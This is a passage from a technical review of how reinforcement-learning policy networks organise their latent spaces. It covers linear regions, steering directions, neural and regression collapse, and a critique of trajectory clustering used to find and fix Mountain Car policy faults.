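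They drew straight lines between consecutive states in an episode and calculated exactly how many borders the lines crossed. They divided this count by the length of the path and the number of hidden units to get a density. Along fixed paths taken from the finished policy, the density rose by only about 50% during training. Along the paths the policy was taking at each stage of training, the density fell because path length grew faster than the number of crossings. Paths made by random actions had similar densities to the finished policy's paths.

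The gradual rise along fixed paths also appeared in lunar lander, which has no repeating gait. With SAC, a different algorithm, the early densities were quite different, but the later pattern was similar. Networks trained to copy an expert's actions showed no general rise. Overall, Cohan and colleagues found little sign that training concentrates linear regions around skilled behaviour. However, they reported only average densities over whole trajectories, so the borders could still cluster where a policy changes from one behaviour to another.

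Other networks show some evidence of such bunching. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic units for explaining a network. They found that the density of polytope borders reflected boundaries between meanings in image classifiers and language models. Early results in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) suggest that the regions in which a language model's output stays nearly the same are much larger than single polytopes. If policies are similar, a behavioural mode would cover many polytopes.

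### Directions instead of regions

Many researchers who study activations describe a behaviour as a direction, where moving the activations further along it makes the behaviour stronger. To change the behaviour, an experimenter adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at every step. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) applies this idea to language models and uses the term "behavioral mode axes", with one mode at each end of an axis, so a mode in this sense doesn't need a region with borders.

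At the last hidden layer, the two descriptions are closely related. The vector wᵢ − wⱼ is the direction that separates action i from action j, and the border between them is a threshold along it. Adding αv to a latent point changes the difference between the two actions' scores by α(wᵢ − wⱼ)·v, which is the same at every point. In the cart example, adding (0, 1.5) gives doing nothing the highest score at (2, 1), but pushing right still scores highest at (5, 1) because that point starts further from the border.

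The descriptions differ when a behaviour lies in the middle of a range. Moderate thrust occupies a slab, so pushing latent points along w will carry them into the slab and then out the other side. No fixed push makes moderate thrust more likely everywhere, but moving each point towards a location inside the slab would.

A straight path between two regions can also cross a third. In the cart example, the policy prefers to push left at (−2, 1) and right at (2, 1). Halfway between them, at (0, 1), it prefers to do nothing. The probability of doing nothing is 0.58 there and 0.27 at each end. Park and colleagues found the same effect in language and image models. At the midpoint of a straight line, outputs that are plausible at both ends become more likely, and those specific to one end become less likely.

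Two studies from 2026 tried fixed directions in reinforcement-learning policies. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small feed-forward policy to cross a grid by either of two routes. It took the upper route 43% of the time. They recorded activations from successful trips along each route and added the difference between the two averages to the policy's activations. The policy then took the upper route 41% of the time. With two more elaborate methods that also compared recorded activations, it did so only 45% and 49% of the time.

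Both routes start from the same state at the fork, so they share a latent point when the choice is made. The recorded differences come from later states and reflect the consequences of the choice. The paper's method therefore calculates how the activations would have to change to make each action more likely, rather than comparing latent points. For a linear action head with softmax, the direction of this change for action i is wᵢ minus the probability-weighted average of all the weight vectors. At (2, 1) in the cart example, this gives about (−0.71, 0.73) for doing nothing and (0.29, −0.27) for pushing right, so the two actions have different directions even though they share a latent point. The method averages these directions over many steps, giving more weight to steps that led to the desired route. Adding the resulting vector in every state raised the share of upper-route trips to 82%.

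That is good evidence that a fixed direction can control a strategy. The comparison was slightly uneven, since the successful method changed both hidden layers and the others changed only the second, but the problem at the fork would arise in either layer. The problem also applies to regions, because most latent points from upper-route trips come from after the decision. Those points may well form a distinct region, but moving the policy towards the region's centre would not necessarily change the decision.

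A fixed direction was much less effective in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed activations partway through a policy network that flies eight simulated quadrotors around obstacles. When the robots had to follow prescribed velocities, adding a fixed direction reduced the average error only from 0.322 to 0.305 metres per second. When they had to fly in square formations, it raised the error from 0.280 to 0.466. A second network that learned to adjust the activations at every step reduced the errors to 0.085 and 0.086.

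Unlike the fixed push, the second network responded to the current state and had been trained on a reward for the task. Comparing the two therefore doesn't establish that the right push depends on where the latent point is. Das and colleagues tested another method that responded to the state without such training, and its errors were 0.294 and 0.315, so responding to the state was not enough by itself. The velocity task also favours adjustable methods, since the target velocity keeps changing.

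The most direct comparison of directions and regions comes from language models. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activation spaces of two models into as many as 32,000 regions. They described each activation by the centre of its region plus an offset along ten local directions. To steer a model, they moved its activations part of the way towards a region's centre. In most settings, this worked better than adding the difference between two average activations. It also worked better than using directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set. In the smaller model, it roughly doubled the median score.

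Directions learned from labelled examples steered the models better than the region centres did, and so did putting an instruction in the prompt, so the results don't show that regions are better in general. Shafran and colleagues also tested which parts of their description held particular information. The centres alone did as well as the full description for facts about a place, such as its continent. For tracking the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy dropped from 80% to 39% without the offsets. Some information was therefore in the choice of region, and some in the position within it. A policy might work the same way, with a region for hovering and an offset that sets the thrust.

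### A continuum of behaviour

Behaviour might also vary smoothly along a curve, with no natural borders. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked a language model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The averaged activations for months lay around a loop. Distances along the loop correlated at 0.89 with differences in the model's answers, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distances. When they moved the activations along the curve, the answers passed through neighbouring values in order, whereas moving them in a straight line made the probability jump between non-neighbouring values.

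Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that predicts the next video frame in Mountain Car. Moving its activations along the curve made the car travel smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while moving them along a straight line produced blurred images and then a sudden jump. Because this network does not choose actions, the result is weak evidence about policies. They also calculated the network's "behaviour", a set of probabilities over positions, from distances between the same activations. The activations and behaviour were therefore bound to agree to some extent, so the predicted frames are better evidence.

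We should expect a continuum in ordinary policies too, because networks built from ReLU, leaky ReLU or Mish units are continuous functions. A small enough change in the state makes only a small change in the latent point. Six of the lander's eight state numbers vary continuously, and the other two record leg contact, which gives four combinations. The latent points that the policy could produce therefore form at most four connected pieces, one for each combination. While the craft is in the air, an unbroken path of possible latent points connects coasting to braking and to every other behaviour.

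A recording can still contain gaps where the craft rarely visits the states in between, where it passes through them in a step or two, or where the network turns a small change of state into a large change in the latent point. Only the last cause is a property of the policy network. To find out which one caused a gap, an experimenter could feed the network the missing states and see where their latent points fall.

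## Whether training gathers latent points by action

Although a policy network is continuous, training could gather its latent points into separate groups. The best-documented case comes from image classifiers.

### Neural collapse

An image classifier ends in the same way as a policy with discrete actions, except that its final layer scores classes such as "dog" and "cat" instead of actions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 classifiers of three designs on seven standard datasets. They kept training long after the networks had labelled almost every training image correctly. In this late phase, four changes happened together, which they named neural collapse:

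- The last hidden layer's activations for each class gathered around the mean of that class.
- The class means ended up equally far from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lined up with the class mean.
- The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

Two matrices describe the gathering. If z is the activation vector of one image, m_c the mean of its class and m the overall mean, then:

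Σ_W = average over images of (z − m_c)(z − m_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over classes of (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ

Σ_W measures the spread within classes and Σ_B the spread between them. With C classes, a common summary is the ratio:

R = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Σ_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Σ_B, a version of division that works for matrices like Σ_B. R is the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them, summed over the directions in which the class means differ and divided by C.

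Suppose a lander's latent points are one-dimensional, and lie at −3, −1 and 1 when it coasts and at −1, 1 and 3 when it brakes. The variance within groups is 2.67 and the variance between them is 1, so R is 1.33. If training moves the points to −11, −10 and −9 for coasting and 9, 10 and 11 for braking, the variances become 0.67 and 100, and R drops to 0.003.

When C class means are arranged at equal angles, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which is the widest equal separation possible. For the lander's four actions, the cosine is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5°. The four means would form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, with the borders between decision regions halfway between them. Collapse would put the latent points well away from these borders.

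The usual training objective explains much of this. Classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy keeps falling as this probability approaches 1, so moving a point further into the correct region lowers it even when the point is already on the right side of the border. In the cart example, doubling the latent point made pushing right more likely. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This discourages large scores, which favours arrangements that separate the classes efficiently.

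The network remains continuous under collapse. As a lander speeds up and its policy changes from coasting to braking, its latent point would still move from one corner of the tetrahedron to another, but mostly within a narrow range of speeds. The theory explains little about these in-between states. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) shows that collapsed arrangements minimise the training loss, but it assumes that each training example's activations can take any value. Its model is defined only at the training examples, so it makes no predictions about other inputs.

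If collapse were complete, every state in which the lander fires its main engine would have the same latent point, whether the craft was braking or hovering. The preference claim would hold as fully as possible for single actions, but the separation claim would fail for any two behaviours that use the same action. Regions for strategies can exist only if collapse is incomplete, because a fully collapsed latent point carries no information beyond the action.

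A low R does not rule out such regions. R excludes any direction in which the class means are the same, so a policy could have an R close to zero and still separate left and right approaches along one of those directions.

### Action collapse in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods train a reinforcement-learning agent by making each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. This resembles training a classifier with the agent's own actions as labels, weighted by their returns. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for neural collapse in policies trained this way, treating the best action in each state as its class, and called this form of it action collapse.

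Their first environment was an idealised version of cliff walking, a small grid with four moves and at most 12 states. They imposed three conditions to make it as balanced as an image dataset:

1. The states are discrete and the agent explores all of them.
2. Each action is the best one in the same number of states.
3. The trained policy visits every state equally often.

Collapse occurred under these conditions. States with the same best action mapped to almost the same latent point, and both the group means and the action head's weight vectors approached the equal-angle arrangement. But gathering at most 12 latent points into four groups is easy for a neural network, so the result is weak evidence about policies that face a continuous range of states.

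Zhou and colleagues also found collapse in a discrete version of Car-Racing, a driving task. This is more impressive, because the car can be in too many situations for a policy to visit them all. It also suggests that collapse doesn't require all three conditions, although the paper calls them necessary.

They did not find this arrangement in Breakout and Pong, two Atari games, where the action head's weight vectors never reached equal lengths and angles. For these games they show measurements of only the weights, so the latent points could still have formed tight groups in a less regular arrangement, which is all the separation claim requires. There is also little reason to expect equal angles in Pong, because its six standard actions have only three different effects on the paddle, and separating actions with the same effect brings no extra reward.

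The paper also proves that collapse is optimal if the action head is fixed in the equal-angle arrangement from the start. Suppose there are K actions with weight vectors w₁ to w_K, all of the same length. The theorem treats the latent point z of each state as a free variable with a maximum length. It then maximises a weighted sum, over all states, of the log-probability of the best action. Each state's term contains only its own latent point, so we can solve for one state at a time. For a state whose best action is k, the task is to minimise:

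f(z) = Σ exp(z·(wⱼ − w_k)), summed over all j other than k

At any point in the direction of w_k, all the exponentials are equal because the angles are equal. Since the weight vectors also sum to zero, the direction of fastest improvement is w_k, and z moves outwards until it reaches its maximum length. No other point is better because f is convex. All states with the same best action therefore have the same ideal latent point, in the direction of that action's weight vector.

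With four actions, weight vectors of length 1 and a maximum length of 3 for z, the best action scores 3 and the others score −1 each, so the softmax gives the best action a probability of 0.95. This probability is the same whether that action is best in ten states or ten thousand, because the states don't affect one another. The theorem therefore doesn't need the three conditions.

The theorem's assumptions remove most of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. The objective rewards the best action in every state, as if the right answers were already known, so the problem becomes one of classification. The theorem also lets each latent point move independently, whereas a real network is continuous and so ties the positions of similar states' latent points to each other. A last hidden layer of ordinary ReLUs could not reach the exact solution, because its activations are never negative.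 The solution requires latent points in the same directions as the weight vectors, which sum to zero and so must have some negative entries.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea by training policies with the action head fixed. In Breakout and Pong, the means of the latent points moved towards equal angles. They plotted the angles between the means but not the spread around them, so the points may not have formed distinct groups. Scores improved in most comparisons, but not all. On the game Qbert, one combination of network and algorithm ended 31% below the version with an ordinary head. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether any given state's latent point ends up at the vector for its best action.

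For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the evidence that latent points gather by action comes from one tiny grid and one driving task. In those two cases, it supports separation and preference for single actions, but not regions that correspond to strategies, because Zhou and colleagues grouped the states only by their best action.

### Policies that imitate an expert

Clearer results come from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. With discrete actions, this is ordinary classification. In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) begin with a car that has to reach a target position and stop there as quickly as possible. The best policy always uses full throttle or full brake until the car arrives, then does nothing. They trained a small network on 5,000 examples of each action. After 1,000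 passes through the data, its three-dimensional latent points had gathered around three mean vectors of equal length, 120° apart.

One of the three groups was certain to be tight, because doing nothing is correct in only one state and the researchers repeated that state 5,000 times. The other two groups are better evidence. Their states vary continuously, and the network had learned to separate states that are almost identical but require opposite actions because they lie on either side of the switch from throttle to brake.

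Qi and colleagues then turned to lunar lander with discrete actions. They trained an expert on the usual eight state numbers with PPO, recorded 500 demonstrations, and cloned the expert with a network that sees only images. An encoder turns four consecutive frames into a list of features, and a six-layer decoder turns the features into scores for the four actions. They examined the features that pass from the encoder to the decoder. To measure the gathering, they took each pair of actions, c and d, and computed:

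CDNV = (σ_c² + σ_d²) / (2 × squared distance between the two means)

Here σ² is the variance within a group. Unlike R, this measure includes spread in every direction. During training, its average over all pairs approached zero, and the group means approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. The features had therefore gathered by action. This result is more informative than it would be at the last hidden layer, because several nonlinear layers separate these features from the scores, and such a decoder could have worked with a much less orderly arrangement.

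For the cloned lander, this is good evidence for separation and preference at the level of single actions. It also suggests that the features of a braking craft and a hovering craft are close together whenever both fire the main engine, which would leave little room for separate modes. Qi and colleagues did not check whether the small remaining differences correspond to different behaviours.

### Grouping by goal

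Continuous actions have no ready-made classes. Qi and colleagues studied two continuous-action tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into a target position and stacking one block on another. They had 500 human demonstrations of pushing and 1,000 demonstrations of stacking from an existing dataset. In both tasks, most of the cloned policies used a diffusion decoder, which generates actions by gradually removing noise.

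They first grouped the actions with k-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of k centres. Five groups scored best on a standard measure of clustering quality. When they sorted the pushing policy's features by these groups, the CDNV rose during training, so features for similar actions were not gathering together.

They then sorted the features by the correction that the block still needed, which consists of a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a rotation. The signs of these three numbers give eight classes, such as "push southwest and turn anticlockwise". Within these classes, the features gathered more tightly as training went on, in both tasks, and the class means moved towards equal lengths and angles.

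This is the closest any of these studies comes to finding regions for strategies, since a correction takes many steps. However, the classes describe where the block is relative to its target, not how the policy responds. Qi and colleagues also tried classes based on behaviour, defined by how the block moved over the expert's next sequence of actions. The features gathered by these classes too, but for pushing, the CDNV was much higher than with the position-based classes. The encoder seems to organise its features mainly by situation. A mode is a way of acting in a situation, so this supports the separation claim only indirectly.

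A falling CDNV does not show that there are gaps between the groups either. Suppose a single feature records the horizontal shift and takes every value from −1 to 1 equally often. If we split the values at zero, each half has a variance of 1/12 and the means are 1 apart, so the CDNV is only 0.08, even though there is no gap between the halves. Any network that devotes more of its features to the block's position will have a lower CDNV for these classes. Qi and colleagues also divided the positions into 64 and 216 classes. The features still gathered, though less strongly, and the CDNV sometimes rose again later in training. A continuum would allow these finer divisions more readily than eight well-separated groups would. However, simply copying the three position coordinates would not produce equal angles between the eight means, so training did more than record the position.

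Grouping the features by these classes improved performance. Using only 100 demonstrations per task, Qi and colleagues first trained the encoder to group its features this way, then trained the whole policy as usual. Across four block shapes, the share of the target that the block covered at the end rose by 10 to 35 percentage points, with the largest gain, from 42% to 77%, for a block shaped like the letter O. On a real robot, successes in ten attempts rose from five to eight on a plain background and, with 200 demonstrations, from six to nine on a cluttered one.

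Part of the gain may have come from the block's exact position, which the pretraining used but the ordinary policy never received. The gain also depended on the encoder. With a different one, DINOv2, the score for the letter B was unchanged at 0.25.

### Ordered groups in navigation

Equal angles make sense for classes with no particular order, but steering directions are ordered, since turning slightly left is closer to going straight than to turning sharply right. Son, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, built this order into a robot that navigates from camera images. They divided the directions to the goal into five classes, from far left to far right, and pretrained the encoder to arrange the class means along a line in that order, with little spread to the side. They then trained the full policy on recorded journeys in the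 usual way.

In a simulated city with four junctions, the success rate rose from 48% without pretraining to 74%. At a simulated indoor junction, it rose from 17% to 91%. Pretraining towards equal angles did worse than no pretraining on three of the four simulated routes and one percentage point better on the fourth.

Son and colleagues also tested whether the direction labels alone explained the improvement. They pretrained an encoder to classify the same five directions with ordinary cross-entropy, and success in the city dropped to 16%. This makes it more likely that the arrangement of the features mattered, although it doesn't settle the question for the pushing tasks. The choice of classes also mattered, since pretraining with three directions instead of five cut success on the same route to 2%.

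The policy without pretraining is more interesting for the hypothesis because its training did not specify how to arrange its features. Its five classes peaked in the right order along the left-to-right axis but overlapped heavily. The peaks for neighbouring "far" and "near" directions were less than 0.06 units apart, on a scale where the features have a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 units after the ordered pretraining. Ordinary imitation therefore produced something closer to a gradient than to five regions, although the classes might have been further apart along axes that this projection misses.

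### Continuous actions and regression collapse

Cloning an expert's continuous actions is a regression problem, so the network predicts numbers rather than a class. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of collapse in regression. They trained networks to imitate experts on three simulated robots, Reacher, Swimmer and Hopper. The networks had three hidden layers of 256 units and minimised the squared error between their outputs and the expert's actions, plus weight decay.

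When an action consisted of n numbers, the latent points collapsed onto an n-dimensional subspace. For Hopper, which has three joint torques, the 256-dimensional latent points ended up almost entirely in three dimensions. The same happened in networks that predict driving commands from camera images or a person's age from a photograph. The collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a very small amount was enough to produce it.

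The reason is easiest to see without the training data. An action head with weights W and n outputs ignores all but n independent directions in latent space. With no weight decay, the latent points that reproduce the actions y exactly, leaving out the head's constants, are:

z = W⁺y + (I − W⁺W)v

The first term produces the action. The second lies entirely in the directions that the action head ignores, and v can be anything, so the latent points are free to spread out. Weight decay makes this spread costly without improving the predictions, so training removes it. Andriopoulos and colleagues proved this in a simplified model that penalises the size of the latent points directly and treats them as free variables. For an action with a single number, the solution is:

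z = k × w × (y − average y)

Here w is the weight vector of the action head and k is a constant. The latent points lie along a line, and each point's position on the line is its action minus the average action.

Regression collapse predicts a continuum of latent points, whereas neural collapse predicts separate clusters. If a lander with continuous actions imitated an expert, regression collapse would place its latent points on a plane, with one coordinate for each of the two engine commands under a suitable choice of axes. If the expert adjusts its thrust smoothly, the points would fill an unbroken patch of the plane. Gaps would appear only where the expert's actions have gaps, for instance if it uses either no thrust or full thrust, and the resulting groups would add no information beyond the actions. The preference claim would hold, because each part of the plane has its own range of thrust,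 but the separation claim would again fail for behaviours that use the same thrust.

Looking at earlier layers may not avoid the problem. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained eight-layer networks to imitate robot experts and found the same collapse in several layers before the output. They note that a regression network's features keep the continuous structure of the targets, rather than collapsing to separate class means as a classifier's do. When several targets were strongly correlated, the features collapsed further, to the number of dimensions along which the targets actually varied.

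The collapsed points need not fill the whole subspace. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) followed up the 2024 work in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, estimating how many independent directions the latent points varied in locally. In heavily collapsed networks for Swimmer and Hopper, the points lay along a single curve, although Swimmer has two torques and Hopper has three. In one HalfCheetah network, the points varied in about 3.6 dimensions, compared with six torques. Networks like these imitated the expert worse, because a single curve cannot cover every combination of two torques.

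In a camera-based version of the running task, policies performed best when the latent points had about as many dimensions as the actions, so a good continuous policy is unlikely to have reduced its latent space to a few isolated points. The follow-up also found that greater depth or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, can cause collapse with little or no weight decay, so weight decay may be less essential than Rangamani and Unal concluded.

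### From imitation to reinforcement learning

All the results on regression collapse in robots come from imitation learning. Reinforcement learning produced the experts for Reacher, Swimmer and Hopper, but the researchers measured the networks that copied them. These networks also had far more opportunity to collapse than most policies do. The Reacher network, for instance, went through the same 1,000 examples 1.5 million times.

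Reinforcement learning should gather latent points less strongly. The agent generates new data as it learns, and the best action in a state can change as the policy improves at later steps. Many policy-gradient algorithms, including the version of PPO that Zhou and colleagues used, add a bonus for spreading out the action probabilities, which works against moving latent points far from the borders. The agent also gains little by separating two actions that lead to almost the same return. For continuous actions, weight decay is the main cause of regression collapse, but standard implementations usually omit it. Remman and Lekkas used 13 components to describe the latent space of their Mountain Car policy, whose action is a single number, whereas a fully collapsed policy would need only one.

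A reinforcement-learning policy's latent points can also come to occupy fewer dimensions when training goes badly. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that policies trained with PPO on Atari games and simulated robots suffer a decline in feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions that their latent points occupy. This decline accompanies a drop in performance from which the policy can't recover, because the network has lost some of its capacity to learn. This is called representation collapse, but despite the similar name, it doesn't involve the latent points gathering by action as neural collapse does. A researcher who finds that a policy's latent points occupy few dimensions would need to check how well the policy still performs before concluding that the points are well organised.

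Qi and colleagues could have compared reinforcement learning with imitation directly in lunar lander, where they had both a PPO expert and a network that imitated it. They reported measurements only for the imitator and left policies trained by reinforcement learning to future work. Running the expert through the same 500 episodes and computing the CDNV of its last hidden layer would show whether its latent points also gather by action.

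## Finding regions by clustering trajectories

The imitation studies sorted latent features by action or situation, then measured how tightly each group clustered. If the discovery claim is right, researchers should be able to find regions without such labels. Remman and Lekkas tried this in Mountain Car. They clustered stretches of trajectory instead of single latent points, hoping to capture behaviour that unfolds over several steps. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this in a policy's latent space.

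### The policy and its recordings

The car's state consists of its position and velocity, and its action sets how hard it pushes left or right. An episode ends when the car reaches position 0.45, high on the right-hand hill. The usual reward is 100 for reaching the goal, minus a penalty for each push that grows with the square of its strength. Remman and Lekkas replaced this with a fixed penalty of 1 per step. An episode's total reward is therefore about 100 minus the number of steps, and a plot of the car's path gives a good idea of how well the policy did.

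They trained the policy with SAC for 100,000 steps, saved a copy every 1,000 steps and kept the best one. Its last hidden layer had 64 units. To cover the whole range of situations, they ran 100 episodes from starting states on a uniform grid of positions and velocities. A SAC policy normally samples its actions from a distribution, so they used the mean action at every step to make the episodes repeatable.

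The grid includes states that the car would rarely reach in a normal episode, such as racing down from the top of the left slope at full speed. Mountain Car episodes normally start near the bottom of the valley. This is a drawback because clustering algorithms like the one in this study find clusters where the data are dense, and here the density depended partly on the experimenters' choice of starting states.

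The policy receives only two numbers, position and velocity, so its latent points lie on a folded sheet of at most two dimensions. Each patch of the sheet corresponds to one or more patches on a plot of position against velocity.

### From 64 dimensions to 13

Remman and Lekkas gave three reasons for reducing the number of dimensions before clustering. Distances are less useful for clustering when there are many dimensions, several of the 64 units were constant or closely correlated with others, and the reduced version produced clusters that made more sense on a plot of position against velocity. The last reason weakens the test, since they preferred the method partly because its clusters looked like behaviours.

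To choose the number of dimensions, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. By trial and error, they settled on keeping 99.9% of the variance, which took 13 directions. The latent points encode at most two independent quantities, but the sheet they form is folded and extends into all 13 directions.

They took only the number 13 from PCA and made the reduced version with PaCMAP. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, designed this method for drawing data in two dimensions. It starts from a PCA layout and then moves the points to reduce a loss that depends on three kinds of pairs:

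- Near pairs join each point to its closest neighbours, after dividing distances by the typical spacing around both points.
- Mid-near pairs join each point to the second closest of six points drawn at random.
- Further pairs join each point to randomly drawn points that are not its neighbours.

By default, there are half as many mid-near pairs as near pairs, and twice as many further pairs. If D is 1 plus the squared distance between two points in the embedding, the loss is:

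Loss = w₁ × (sum of D / (10 + D) over near pairs) + w₂ × (sum of D / (10,000 + D) over mid-near pairs) + w₃ × (sum of 1 / (1 + D) over further pairs)

Near and mid-near pairs attract because their terms grow with distance. A near pair adds 0.17 to its sum when the points are 1 unit apart and 0.91 when they are 10 units apart. Further pairs repel, but only at close range, since their term falls from 0.33 at 1 unit to 0.01 at 10 units. The weights change over 450 rounds of adjustment. The weight on mid-near pairs starts at 1,000, which settles the overall layout, and is zero for the last 250 rounds. During those rounds, neighbours still attract and non-neighbours still repel, which refines the local structure.

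Each point has the same number of near pairs regardless of how crowded its surroundings are, so the embedding may not preserve differences in density. This matters because the next step finds clusters by density.

The number of neighbours per point made more difference than any other setting. Remman and Lekkas plotted two-dimensional embeddings with many values, chose the value that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories orderly, and then used it in 13 dimensions. Because they chose the value for its separation, they could not treat separate clusters in the result as independent evidence of clusters in the original data, especially since embeddings can show clusters that the data lack, as Wang and colleagues warn.

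### Cutting and grouping the trajectories

The clustering algorithm was TRACLUS. Lee, Han and Whang (2007) developed it in *Trajectory Clustering* to find common stretches in the tracks of hurricanes and wild animals. Two hurricanes may follow the same path for a while and then separate, and an algorithm that compares whole tracks would miss the part they share.

TRACLUS first replaces each trajectory with a chain of straight segments. Longer segments shorten the description of the path but follow it less closely. The algorithm balances the two by adding the logarithms of the segments' lengths to the logarithms of their deviations from the path. It extends a segment one point at a time, and cuts when this sum would be larger for the straight line than for the original points. The balance depends on the unit of length, because Lee and colleagues encode every distance to a precision of one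 unit. A latent space has no natural unit, so stretching all its coordinates could move the cuts without changing the policy's behaviour.

In TRACLUS, the distance between two segments has three parts: how far apart they are sideways, how far apart they are lengthwise, and how much their directions differ. Two parallel segments of length 4 that lie side by side, 1 unit apart, are at distance 1. If one points the other way, the distance is 5. Two stretches that cross the same patch of latent space in opposite directions can therefore end up in different clusters. The hypothesis is only about where the points are, so a TRACLUS cluster is not quite a region.

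TRACLUS then groups the segments. Two segments are neighbours if the distance between them is at most ε, and a segment with enough neighbours is a core segment. Each cluster starts as a core segment and its neighbours. TRACLUS then adds the neighbours of any core segments among those, and so on. Segments that don't end up in any cluster are noise.

Clusters grow in chains, so they can have any shape, but two segments in the same cluster can be far apart. If the latent points have no gaps between them, a chain could link states where the car pushes left to states where it pushes right. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rejected this kind of clustering for their recordings of behaviour, partly because the method needs clear gaps in density, which continuous data often lack.

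To choose ε, Remman and Lekkas followed the original entropy rule. If nᵢ is the number of neighbours of segment i, counting itself, then:

pᵢ = nᵢ / (sum of all n)

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The rule picks the ε with the lowest H. If ε is tiny, each segment has only itself as a neighbour, and if ε is huge, every segment is a neighbour of every other. In both cases all the pᵢ are equal and H is at its maximum, which is 2 bits for four segments. If three of the four are close together and the fourth is far away, a moderate ε gives neighbour counts of 3, 3, 3 and 1, and H drops to 1.90 bits.

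The rule detects uneven crowding, which is not the same as clustering. If the four segments form two tight pairs, each has two neighbours and H returns to its maximum of 2 bits, even though the clusters are obvious. The minimum can also be shallow. For the hurricane tracks, H varied by no more than about 0.14 bits over the range of ε that Lee and colleagues tried. They used the rule to find a plausible range, then chose a value by inspecting the results and applying domain knowledge. The number of clusters depended heavily on this choice, with nine at ε = 25, seven at 30 and three at 35.

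Remman and Lekkas counted a segment as a core segment if it had at least the average number of neighbours, rounded up. Lee and colleagues recommend a higher threshold, the average plus 1 to 3. A lower threshold tends to produce fewer, larger clusters.

With these settings, TRACLUS classified many of the car's segments as noise. Remman and Lekkas moved each of these into the cluster whose nearest segments were closest to it on average, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. This gave every step of every episode a cluster, but it discarded the noise labels, which can be informative. In the elk data, one busy corner of the map contained no cluster, and Lee and colleagues found that the elk there had followed different paths. Noise in a latent space could likewise mean that the policy has no common pattern there. The Mountain Car paper doesn't report how many segments were noise,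 so some of its mixed clusters may be mixed only because of this step.

### Seventeen clusters or forty-two

In the full 64-dimensional latent space, the procedure found 17 clusters. After PaCMAP, it found 42, and many of the original borders remained. Plotted by position and velocity, the 17 clusters had clear borders, but many contained accelerations in opposite directions. The 42 clusters looked more consistent. Remman and Lekkas suggested that PaCMAP arranges the data in a form that suits TRACLUS, but they described their comparison as brief and left the reason to further work.

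Smaller clusters would be more consistent anyway. Suppose the latent points lie evenly along a line, and the policy pushes left on one side of some border and right on the other. If we cut the line into 17 equal pieces, at most one piece contains both pushes, so at most 5.9% of the points are in a mixed cluster. With 42 pieces, at most 2.4% are, although we have learned nothing new about the policy. It would have been fairer to adjust ε in the full space until it also gave 42 clusters, then calculate how often two segments from the same cluster push in the same direction. Remman and Lekkas instead judged consistency by eye, from plots that left out some similar episodes for clarity.

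The mixed clusters are a problem for the preference claim because each must straddle the flat border between pushing left and pushing right. The latent points may run across the border without a gap, in which case no natural region there has a preferred push. Or there may be separate regions that TRACLUS joined, either through a chain of neighbours or when the noise was moved. The clusters alone cannot settle this, but a histogram of w·z + b, the action head's output before the tanh, might. It would show whether the values for all the recorded steps fall into two groups with a gap around zero or spread evenly across zero.

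### Two repairs

Remman and Lekkas then looked at an area of the position–velocity plot where the car has almost exactly enough energy to climb straight to the goal. They identified two openings that they considered mistakes and forced the car to do something else:

| Starting position | Starting velocity | Forced opening | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | 0.028 | Push left for one step | 17 | 22 |
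| −0.7 | 0 | Push right for three steps | 37 | 41 |

Since each step lowers the return by 1, the car reached the goal five steps sooner in one case and four in the other. The original episodes took about 83 and 63 steps.

These are real improvements, but basic physics would have led to the same opening moves. In the standard simulator, a full push to the right adds 0.0015 to the car's velocity at each step, and the slope changes it by −0.0025 × cos(3 × position). From position −0.35, the car needs a velocity of about 0.0282 to get past the stretch where the slope is stronger than the engine. It started at 0.028, so a direct climb narrowly fails and the car has to go back for more speed. From rest at −0.7, a steady full push to the right reaches the goal, so there is no reason to start with anything else.

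Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that in such a simple task, domain knowledge alone could have revealed the faults. They also used it throughout the repairs, to choose the area based on its energy margin, interpret the clusters there, and work out the new openings by hand. The clusters may have helped them describe the faults, but the experiment doesn't show that clusters can locate faults. To show that, they would also have needed to force different openings in clusters that looked healthy. If those changes had often helped too, the clusters would have been a poor guide to where the policy was failing.

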